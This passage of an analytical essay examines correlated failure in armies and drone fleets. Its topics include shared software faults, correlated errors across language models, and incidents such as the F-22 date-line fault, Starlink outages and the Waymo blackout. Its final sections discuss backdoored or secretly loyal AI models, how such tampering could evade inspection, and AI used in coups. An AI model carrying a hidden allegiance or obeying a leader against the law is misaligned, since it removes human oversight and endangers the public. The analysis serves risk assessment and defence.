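The answers then spread by phone and among friends. Burns (2014), in *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*, reports that four officers were at the hub of the exchanges. The general said that without them the cheating would probably never have happened. If he was right, the officers' influence on one another turned a widespread temptation into a joint failure at one base, and removing those four would have prevented about 75 other offences.

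None of the 79 reported the cheating, though evidence of it went back to November 2011, about two years before it was discovered. The Air Force secretary said that things could have been very different if one person had spoken up. If each of the 79 had decided independently, with even a 5% chance of reporting it over that period, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been under 2%. So either almost nobody was willing to report it, or their decisions were linked. A link is easy to believe, because most of them would have been reporting themselves and their friends.

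While Malmstrom was short of officers, the Air Force brought in crews from the other two bases. That was a sensible use of redundancy as long as those crews had not been doing the same thing.

### Refusal that spreads between peers

An experiment can separate influence from shared circumstances more cleanly than desertion and cheating records can. In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In his baseline version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage, and the other 14 (35%) refused at some point.

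In a variation that Milgram published in *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), each participant worked beside two actors posing as volunteers. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only four of 40 participants went to the end. The actors followed a script, so the participants' refusals came from mutual influence rather than from a hidden condition that also made the actors refuse.

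Putting these two rates into THERP's dependence formula gives a = (0.90 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.85, which is between THERP's "high" and "complete" levels. This figure measures the combined effect of two refusals, and it isn't a correlation for a real group because Milgram decided in advance that the peers would refuse. Among three real volunteers, the first to act might just as easily have set an example of obedience. In another of Milgram's variations, an actor gave the shocks while the participant did a supporting task, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end.

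The volunteers could walk out without punishment, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may face prison or worse. This threat probably makes soldiers less willing to refuse first. It may also make them more influenced by others who refuse, because a commander finds it harder to punish 100 people than one.

### Rival forces

Some rulers try to limit joint disloyalty by splitting their forces. They keep a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia alongside the army, with separate commanders and often separate recruits, so that a plot in one is less likely to reach the others. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, and it resembles buying backup pumps from a different manufacturer.

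Suppose an army and a guard each have a 5% chance of turning against the ruler in a given year, and a coup succeeds only if both do. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, both turn in 2.6% of years. If separate recruitment and command cut the correlation to 0.05, the figure falls to 0.5%. The 5% chances and the correlations are assumptions, and the calculation also assumes that the guard's existence does not affect the army's loyalty.

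The political scientist Erica De Bruin tested the practice in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced. But creating a rival force can anger the regular army and provoke the attempt that the ruler feared. In the example, if the new guard doubled the army's chance of turning to 10%, both forces would turn in about 0.8% of years. That is still well below 2.6%, but in most of the years when the army turned, it would face a guard that was still loyal. De Bruin found that such a split between armed forces can turn a failed coup into a civil war.

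## Copies and versions of software

A ruler who splits his forces among different commanders hopes they won't all turn on him together. Software engineers have tried something similar since the 1970s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task, all the programs run on every input, and the system acts on the majority's answer. A fleet of drones that all run copies of one program lacks this variety.

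### Why copies fail together

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini explain in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a program fails when an input triggers a fault that has been in the code since somebody wrote or changed it. They represent all possible demands as points in a space. The points that the program handles wrongly every time make up its failure set. A program can't wear out as a pump can, and its failures look random only because nobody can predict which demand will come next.

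Copies of a program have the same failure set. If two copies each fail on 1% of demands and always receive the same demand, they fail together on 1% of demands, not the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. For software faults, β and ρ are then both 1. Extra copies protect against a broken circuit or a dead battery, but not against a mistake in the code.

In the field, copies rarely receive exactly the same demand. Two drones over one valley record it from different angles and hold different data in memory, and these small differences can keep them from failing together. Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, ran two copies of its software on machines that were not exactly synchronized. According to Littlewood and colleagues, this setup tolerated 82% of software failures, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the two machines were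 seldom in the same state. If the other 18% were joint failures, β for the pair was about 0.18.

How well slightly different inputs protect copies of a program from failing together depends on the fault. In an experiment described by Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made a program fail, altered them slightly, and ran the program again. For some faults the program never failed again, and for others it failed 99% of the time. A fault that appears only at one exact combination of clock time and position will probably affect one drone at a time, but a fault that makes the software misread any snow-covered vehicle could affect every drone over a snowy battlefield.

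The same review cites a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of use. Suppose 10,000 drones in constant use share one such fault. If each drone faces its own demands, about two drones fail each year. If they all face the same demands, all 10,000 fail at once, on average once in 5,000 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, as with the sentries and the stew.

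Local differences protect much less against a hidden instruction in the master program, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that all the drones will encounter at the same time.

A buyer who doesn't know how reliable his program is also has reason to expect joint failures. Suppose nine out of ten drone programs on the market never fail, the tenth fails on 10% of demands, and the buyer can't tell them apart. On average, his program fails on 1% of demands. But two copies of it that meet unrelated demands both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.001, which is ten times what independence would give. This excess disappears once he knows which program he bought, because his drones' failures on unrelated demands are then independent.

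### Why separately written programs fail together

Programs can also fail together when their programmers have never communicated. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. They define θ(x) as the proportion whose program would fail on input x, so θ is higher for harder inputs.

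If an engineer picks one programmer at random, the program fails on input x with probability θ(x), and on a random input with probability E[θ], the average over all inputs. Now suppose the engineer picks two programmers separately. On a given input x, knowing that the first program fails says nothing about the second beyond what x already says, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

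P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Independence would give E[θ]², so the variance of θ measures the excess. It is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but they land tails together 26% of the time, not 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

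Programs can fail together much more often than independence predicts, even when no input is very hard. In one example, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. A single program then fails on 0.02% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.0006% of inputs, about 145 times as often as independence predicts, although the correlation between their failures is only 0.03. A majority vote of five programs fails about a hundredth as often as a single program, but if failures were independent it would fail less than a hundred-thousandth as often. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

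Adding programs can even make a majority vote less reliable. If more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, the majority of programs will probably get it wrong too, and adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the vote's failure probability falls until there are seven programs and then rises.

This derivation also applies outside software. It has the same structure as the beta-binomial model described earlier, and θ could equally be the share of sentries who would miss an intruder on a given night. Applying it to sentries assumes that they are a random sample from one population and do not influence each other.

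The result is also an average over many pairs of programs. Two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together, but an engineer would need a lot of testing to know that he had such a pair.

### Different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programmers work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let them use different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, the same reasoning gives

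P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

A variance can't be negative, but a covariance can. When it is, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of a drone's demands come by day and half by night. Programs written with method A, which relies on colour, fail on 2% of daytime demands and 10% of night-time ones. Programs written with method B, which relies on heat, do the reverse. Every program fails on 6% of demands overall. Two programs that both use colour fail together on 0.52% of demands, independent programs would do so on 0.36%, and one of each fails together on only 0.20%. (All these rates are invented.)

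Most engineers cannot count on a negative covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls it unlikely, but notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case. More exactly, a program developed by method A and one developed by method B fail together no more often than the average of the rates for two A programs and two B programs. The mixed pair can still fail together more often than two programs developed by the better method if the other method is much poorer.

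Teams kept separate can't warn each other about a mistake in the specification, and sending every team a correction partly undoes the separation. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but that Boeing decided against this for the 777. Boeing reasoned that separate versions would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which was an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor.

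### From student programmers to coding agents

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, often because of mistakes in the same few geometric calculations.

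Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI systems that write and correct code on their own (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They made 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

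Most of these joint failures seem to come from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, thin triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so those programs gave the wrong answer. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

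Ron and colleagues' counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, which account for all but 10 of the 429 joint failures. By the formula Zitrou gives for β, about 41% of all program failures had a shared cause. Leaving out the worst program raises that to 88%, because no other program shared most of its failures.

Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average majority vote of three. Ron and colleagues present this as evidence that N-version programming is useful even when failures are correlated. Splitting the averages by cause, using the pattern of 18 programs and 419 inputs, suggests that voting was less effective against shared mistakes.

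| Source of failures | Average for one program | Average for a vote of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | Less than 1 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures unique to one program but only a sixth of the shared ones. A single program has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18 that fail on the shared inputs. A vote of three fails on those inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18, which happens in 31% of combinations. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is 0.375 on those inputs. If θ had been above 0.5, voting would have increased the shared failures.

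More than half of the 48 programs never fail, and using any one of them would be better than voting. But the 200 acceptance tests would not reliably identify them, since a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing.

### Voting inside each drone or mixing the fleet

A military that has several versions of a program can install three of them in every drone and have them vote, or it can give different drones different versions. Suppose the military chose its versions at random from the 48, and all 1,000 drones in a fleet receive one of the 419 shared inputs at the same moment.

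| Arrangement | What happens on a shared input |
| --- | --- |
| One program for the whole fleet | 37.5% chance that all 1,000 fail |
| The same vote of three in every drone | 31% chance that all 1,000 fail |
| All 48 programs in equal numbers | About 375 drones fail |

The second arrangement makes errors rarer but keeps the fleet uniform, so any remaining error still affects every drone. The third doesn't reduce the average number of failures, but it rules out losing the whole fleet to this mistake. It suits a mission that can succeed with 600 drones. If one wrong launch would be a disaster, it is the worst of the three, because it makes some wrong decisions certain.

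Mixing programs also worsens results if one of them is clearly best. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97 when their programs voted, but the better of the two models scored 0.98 alone.

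When programs were drawn from all the models, a vote among three raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure for a vote among five was 44%. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, these figures fell to 27% and 24%. Using different programming languages helped a little, and rewording the request made almost no difference. For software written by AI, using different models therefore adds more useful variety than changing the instructions, but it still achieves less than half of the possible gain.

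Nogueira and colleagues also found that programs failed together more on edge cases, such as inputs at the largest permitted size. The similarity score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. Much of this difference is probably due to there being about twice as many edge-case tests, since the score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same.

Different failures can also share a cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most contained the same mistake, which was to use the overall size of a grid instead of the layout of the values on it. Someone investigating 34 drone crashes might similarly see 16 kinds of accident and miss the mistake behind most of them. The twelve models did not include the largest of their time, so stronger models may behave differently.

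### Correlated judgement between AI models

Drones may also rely on AI models for judgements, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. There is little public data on how often such models misjudge the same military scenes, but researchers have measured how language models err on questions and forecasts.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often.

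More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and asked whether they gave the same answer. Accurate models have few such questions, and those may have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the official key. So it isn't safe to assume that better models will make failures in a mixed fleet either more or less correlated.

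Forecasting gives a more direct estimate of correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions about events that had already been decided. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

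The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the human range comes from other research, which used different questions. An unexpected outcome also surprises every forecaster, which raises the correlation between forecasters' errors, whether they are human or not. However, all three models shared a clear bias, as each tended to overestimate the chance that the answer was "yes".

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of one model. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the effective-number formula the ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market got 67.6% of questions right and a single agent got 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy was about the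 same with five, 20 or 40 agents.

The agents could see the market price, so they might have influenced each other. But when Begin and colleagues ran agents separately, copies of one model still had an average correlation of 0.68. Agents running different models had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question because the program normally picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Eckhardt and Lee's model fits this well if θ is the chance that one copy gets a given question wrong. With no randomness, the copies behave identically, so θ is 0 or 1 for every question. More randomness moves θ away from those extremes and lowers its variance. As this predicts, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation between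 copies' mistakes from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. Raising it to 1.5 cut the correlation to 0.21, but accuracy fell by about seven percentage points.

Training also affects the correlation. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the kinds of answer that people or other judges preferred. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. Preference optimization may therefore make a group of copies less diverse while making each copy more useful.

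These effective numbers are far below the 11 to 17 estimated for desertion in a Union Army company, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Desertion is a very different kind of failure, and the agents were answering questions designed to catch common misconceptions, which probably raised their correlation.

### A beta factor for software with no failure record

Nuclear engineers have to estimate joint failure in control software before it has ever failed in service, and a military buying a new drone fleet faces a similar problem. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-step method from Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre.

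Analysts first estimate how often one copy of the software fails. Since there are no failures to count, they use human reliability analysis, the kind of method used to estimate control-room errors, to judge how likely the developers were to make a mistake and leave it in. In the laboratory's example, this gives a failure probability of 0.000187 per demand.

The second step divides that probability between individual and shared failures. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, score the software on eight subjects and add up the points:

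β = (sum of the scores) / 100,000

The two subjects that carry the most points are the lack of diversity in the software and the similarity of the inputs, at up to 23,976 each. The other six include testing, safety culture and how well people understand the system. β can range from 0.001 to 0.999. The same authors' hardware version stops at 0.3, because copies of a program can be far more alike than units of the same equipment.

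Their example is a system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. It has four divisions, each with its own sensors and two processors that judge whether the readings call for a shutdown. All eight processors run the same software. The ordinary beta-factor model puts each part in only one group, so Shorthill and colleagues use a modified version in which a processor can belong to several, each with its own β. Here every processor belongs to the group of eight and to a pair that shares its sensors. The share of failures that affect one processor alone is whatever remains:

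individual share = 1 − (β_all + β_division)

| Processors that fail | Share of hardware failures | Share of software failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One alone | 83% | 0.3% |
| Both in one division | 12% | 57% |
| All eight | 4.5% | 43% |

A model with layered groups captures the effect of different local inputs better than a single β could. A drone fleet might have layers such as one group for all drones that run the same program and smaller groups for drones that receive the same video feed.

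The scores are engineering judgements and can produce odd results. A second set of processors in the same system counts the votes of the first. The processors in this second set all run the same software on the same inputs, so a software fault should disable nearly all of them together. Yet the method gives them a β of 0.57 and treats the other 43% of their software failures as individual, because good marks for analysis and testing lower β. Testing makes software fail less often, but any fault it misses is still in every copy. A defence ministry that used this scoring for drones could similarly understate the risk that they fail together.

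Bao and colleagues conclude that shared software failures hardly affect the reliability of the whole shutdown system. They put the system's failure probability at 1.27 in a million, and more than 95% of that comes from control rods that jam together. The chance that software disables all eight processors is about 80 in a million, some 60 times the failure probability of the whole system. The low total must therefore depend on other ways of shutting down the reactor, and the plant has a separate protection system and manual controls that can do this.

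Some guidance avoids estimating β. Bao and colleagues describe a 2021 document from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American industry group, under which analysts assume a software fault has disabled the entire system and then calculate how much the risk of reactor damage rises. They object that this can hide the safety benefits of digital equipment. But for a drone fleet with no failure record, the method avoids the need to guess a correlation. A planner would assume that every drone with the same software had stopped working and ask whether the remaining forces could still hold the line.

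## Shared software, networks and command in deployed fleets

Deployed fleets have often lost only some of their members, so assuming that all drones with the same software stop at once is a cautious way to plan. How many are lost depends on what they share. The main coupling factors in a software-driven force are the program (or, for an AI model, its weights, the numbers that training produces), its updates, the networks and navigation signals it needs, and the credentials used to command it.

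### A program that had never crossed the date line

The F-22s whose computers failed near the international date line in February 2007 shared a software fault. According to Time magazine, none of the jets' 1.7 million lines of code dealt with crossing the line. The Air Force admitted to a navigation software problem but would not discuss the date-line rumour, FlightGlobal reported.

Sources disagree on how many jets failed. CNAS says eight. Cole (2007), in *Software issues force Raptors to turn back*, says 12 jets were deployed, and FlightGlobal reports that all 12 turned back. The lowest count, six, comes from a weak source, a newspaper report that Midnight Mike (2007) copied to an aviation forum. The same report says the Air Force was fixing roughly 87 F-22s. If all 87 had the fault, between 7% and 14% of them encountered the condition that triggered it.

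The jets got back to Hawaii by following their refueling tankers, which were a different type of aircraft and could still navigate. This diversity was useful, but the Air Force had not planned it. *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (Johnson, 2007), an Air Force article, reports that ten F-22s reached Japan about a week later with the problem corrected.

*When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog post based on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a more recent case in which the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025. The boats, which ran Anduril's autonomy software Lattice, rejected their inputs and idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. Idling is sensible for one boat that gets a command it can't use, but a whole group of idling boats is a hazard to every other vessel in the exercise. A rule such as "if in doubt, stop" is therefore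 a shared disposition too, and engineers who test one machine at a time will see its benefit but not this hazard.

Robotaxis have a similar rule. On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says that calls to the police began at 8:57 p.m. and that the police suspected a system failure. A traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said at least 100 taxis had stopped. Hart (2026) puts the city's fleet at more than 500, and Briefly's *Over 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan in mass fleet failure* puts it at more than 1,000. The failure may therefore have stopped a tenth of the fleet, a fifth, or more. The cause was still under investigation in early April, and nobody could say whether the cars shared a faulty program, a faulty network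 or something else.

### Updates spread faults and repairs

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was under 1% of all Windows computers, because most don't run CrowdStrike's software. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Customers' machines that were switched off or offline during that time did not receive it. Many of the others took days to recover, because somebody had to repair them by hand.

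The same channel can also deliver a repair. Lockheed Martin rushed corrected software to Hawaii for the F-22s, and the same correction would work on every jet. An army that discovers a flaw in its soldiers' training has to retrain them all, and some will learn the correction better than others. Common code therefore has a high β, but a fault may not last long once it is discovered. How much a quick repair helps depends on whether the force survives its first encounter with the fault.

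### Ten thousand satellites and one core network

Ukraine's army relies on thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. On July 24, 2025, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote that "Starlink is down across the entire front", according to a Reuters report in Arab News, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. The Kyiv Independent's *Global Starlink outage affects Ukrainian soldiers on the frontlines* quotes a SpaceX vice-president who said the outage lasted about two and a half hours and blamed internal software that runs the core network.

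Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so it can lose many of them and still work. But they all depended on the same software, so more satellites would not have helped that evening.

The outage didn't stop the drones entirely. The commander said that his units flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. The number of failures therefore depends on whether losing the satellite link counts as a failure. Nearly every member that used Starlink lost its link, but fewer were unable to do their task, and nobody has published that smaller number.

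Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) reports that another global outage the following month left two dozen of the US Navy's drone boats drifting off California for almost an hour, apparently with no other way to receive commands. A Navy report on tests in April 2025 had already found that Starlink struggled when operators controlled many vehicles at once. This is a form of mutual influence, since each boat's traffic leaves less capacity for the others. A test with one boat would not reveal the problem.

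### Waiting for a remote operator

The best-documented fleet failure happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote operator that it can go, and waits for the answer.

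Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator the timeline. Lights began failing around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. Around 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, the answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day in most areas.

The five quiet hours make sense if the operators were a shared component with limited capacity. Suppose they can clear 600 requests an hour. At 550 an hour, hardly any car waits long. At 700, the backlog grows by 100 every hour, and after one hour a new request waits ten minutes. About a quarter more requests is enough to make a working system fail. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, which is enough when cars need help at different times.

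Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some for ordinary reasons such as traffic. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice the number in the area, but The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals, so at least 767 of the 829 cars never needed one.

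By that count the fleet did well, but a car that blocks a road for 20 minutes can do harm before it drives away. SFCTA says Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company.

The power cut also affected several supporting systems at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that it disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, and Waymo's depots lost power. A planner who treated the phone network as a backup for the traffic lights would have been relying on two systems fed by the same substation.

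Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional blackout. According to a company director in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), cars that receive this notice won't need to contact an operator at dark traffic lights. This removes the queue, but it makes the notice a shared component. If somebody sent it by mistake, cars across a whole region would start driving less cautiously at the same moment.

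### A message to one boat

A wrong command can also cause a failure in machines that work properly. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled*, a blog post quoting a press account, describes an operator on a dock who accidentally sent a drone boat a message that unlocked its autonomous mode. The boat eventually advanced on a man in the water, and another crew pulled him out about three minutes after the trouble began. A Reuters report in Dawn mentions what seems to be the same accident, which happened during a US Navy test in 2025.

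The message went to a single boat, so only that boat failed. Had it gone to every boat with the same accepted credentials, it could have released every lock. The table lists this case with the others whose numbers are reasonably clear.

| Shared component | Incident | Failed | Did not fail | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program | F-22s, 2007 | 6 to 12 jets | The rest of about 87 | About a week's delay |
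| Update | CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Over 99% of Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair |
| Network | Navy drone boats, August 2025 | About 24 boats | Apparently none | Almost an hour |
| Remote operators | Waymo, December 2025 | 62 cars retrieved, many more delayed | About 767 of 829 never needed retrieval | About an hour of long waits, then suspension |
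| Command | Navy drone boat, 2025 | 1 boat | At least 1 other | About 3 minutes |

These cases can't be used to estimate β for fleets in general. They became known because many machines failed or because somebody nearly died, and nobody has counted the faults that stopped only one machine and made no news.

### Whose orders a machine accepts

All of these were errors. Loyalty needs a different definition for machines because they don't swear oaths. Here it means both whose commands a machine accepts and what its design or training makes it do. A credential, such as a secret digital key, usually determines whose commands it accepts. If a thief has the key, the drone obeys the thief and is working as its engineers intended. A soldier who gets a strange order may notice that the voice is wrong, telephone headquarters, or decide that the order is mad, but a drone makes only the checks that somebody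 built into it.

The rightful holder of a credential can also use it in ways the force did not expect. Marine Link cites a 2025 Reuters report that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. An analyst in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) explains that sea drone operators use the antennas to guide the drones and identify targets. For a drone crew, the owner's decision had much the same effect as the software failure of July 2025. But the network operated as its owner directed, and whether that counts as disloyal depends on whether one thinks it was supposed to serve SpaceX or its customer.

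The same ambiguity affects governments. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do the work of those others. One danger it describes is AI that is openly loyal to a head of state or another leader rather than to the law. If such a leader orders an unlawful attack, every machine obeys. The leader would not consider this a failure, but anyone relying on soldiers to refuse unlawful orders would have lost that safeguard completely.

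### One allegiance in every copy

Davidson and his co-authors also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into an AI system without its users' knowledge. They worry that such a system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helped build.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish several forms of tampering that would look very different in a fleet's records. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, so ordinary performance tests have a good chance of finding it. A basic backdoor, which they consider already feasible, makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular signal. The fleet's records would show no failures from the backdoor until the signal came, and might then show all of them at once. A sophisticated secret loyalty would need no signal, because the model would look for ways to serve its hidden master in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged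 that models could not yet do this but might soon be able to, though that judgement could quickly go out of date.

Shared software can make a drone fleet more likely than a human force to turn as a whole, even when each drone is less likely to be disloyal than each human. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has planted a hidden allegiance in the program that 1,000 drones share, and that each of 1,000 guards has a 1% chance of being disloyal. On average, one drone and ten guards are disloyal. But the chance that more than half are disloyal is 1 in 1,000 for the drones and only about 1 in 20,000 for the guards, even if the guards' loyalties have a correlation of 0.1 (in the beta-binomial model).

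A plotter also needs far more people to keep the secret when subverting an army one soldier at a time than when subverting a drone fleet through its software supplier. If each soldier approached has a 2% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, the plotter can recruit 500 without being reported only about once in 24,000 attempts. The silence of 79 missile officers at Malmstrom, which lasted up to two years, suggests that the true chance is higher. If three people at the supplier are enough, and each has the same 2% chance of reporting the plot, it goes unreported 94% of the time, whether the fleet has 100 drones or 100,000.

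Uniformity also helps inspectors somewhat. Vetting 1,000 guards takes 1,000 investigations, each fairly shallow, while inspectors of a drone fleet can spend the whole budget on one program, provided they also confirm that every drone runs the version they examined. This approach works better for ordinary code than for AI models. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model learns its behaviour from training data, so tampering may leave no suspicious line of code for an inspector to find. They describe checks on the data, tests of the finished model and monitoring in use, but consider all three underdeveloped.

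A hidden allegiance trained into a model might not appear in every copy on the same demand. Copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, as the experiments on software versions showed. If each copy acted on the allegiance 60% of the time, about 600 of 1,000 drones would do so on a given demand, as in the shock model with r = 0.6. That could be enough for a coup, but about 400 drones would still obey orders, and an allegiance that appears that often is easier to catch in testing.

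### More suppliers

The obvious defence is to buy from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier's drones have a 1% chance of failing as a group on a given demand, and a tenth of that chance comes from causes that affect every supplier. The table shows the results for suppliers with equal shares of the fleet. All the rates are assumptions.

| Suppliers | At least one supplier's drones fail | At least half the fleet fails | Whole fleet fails |
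| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The average number of drones lost is the same in every row. Adding a second supplier cuts the chance of total failure to about a ninth, but it nearly doubles the chance of losing at least half the fleet, since either supplier's failure is now enough. With four suppliers, the chance of losing at least half the fleet also falls sharply. Going from four to ten suppliers helps very little, because causes that affect every supplier's drones set a minimum risk, and the chance that at least one supplier's drones fail keeps rising.

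Whether that last probability matters depends on the harm. Ten suppliers are much better than one against a coup that needs most of the fleet. But they are worse if 100 disloyal drones could destroy the capital, because each extra supplier is another possible source of disloyal drones. Sagan worried about extra guards for the same reason. Parts of a split fleet could also fight each other, as rival human forces sometimes have.

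Suppliers may share more causes of failure than a buyer thinks. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a near future in which a handful of AI models write almost all new code, so that subverting one compromises software across the economy. Two drone makers with separate offices and owners could then have the same hidden fault because their engineers used the same model. Both makers' drones may also depend on Starlink.

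More suppliers help only if one can take over from another. The Navy's report on its April 2025 tests identified problems with radios from one company and a network system from another, in addition to Starlink. If a boat has links from three suppliers and each link fails independently 1% of the time, the boat loses contact about 3% of the time if it needs all three links, but only 0.0001% of the time if any one is enough.

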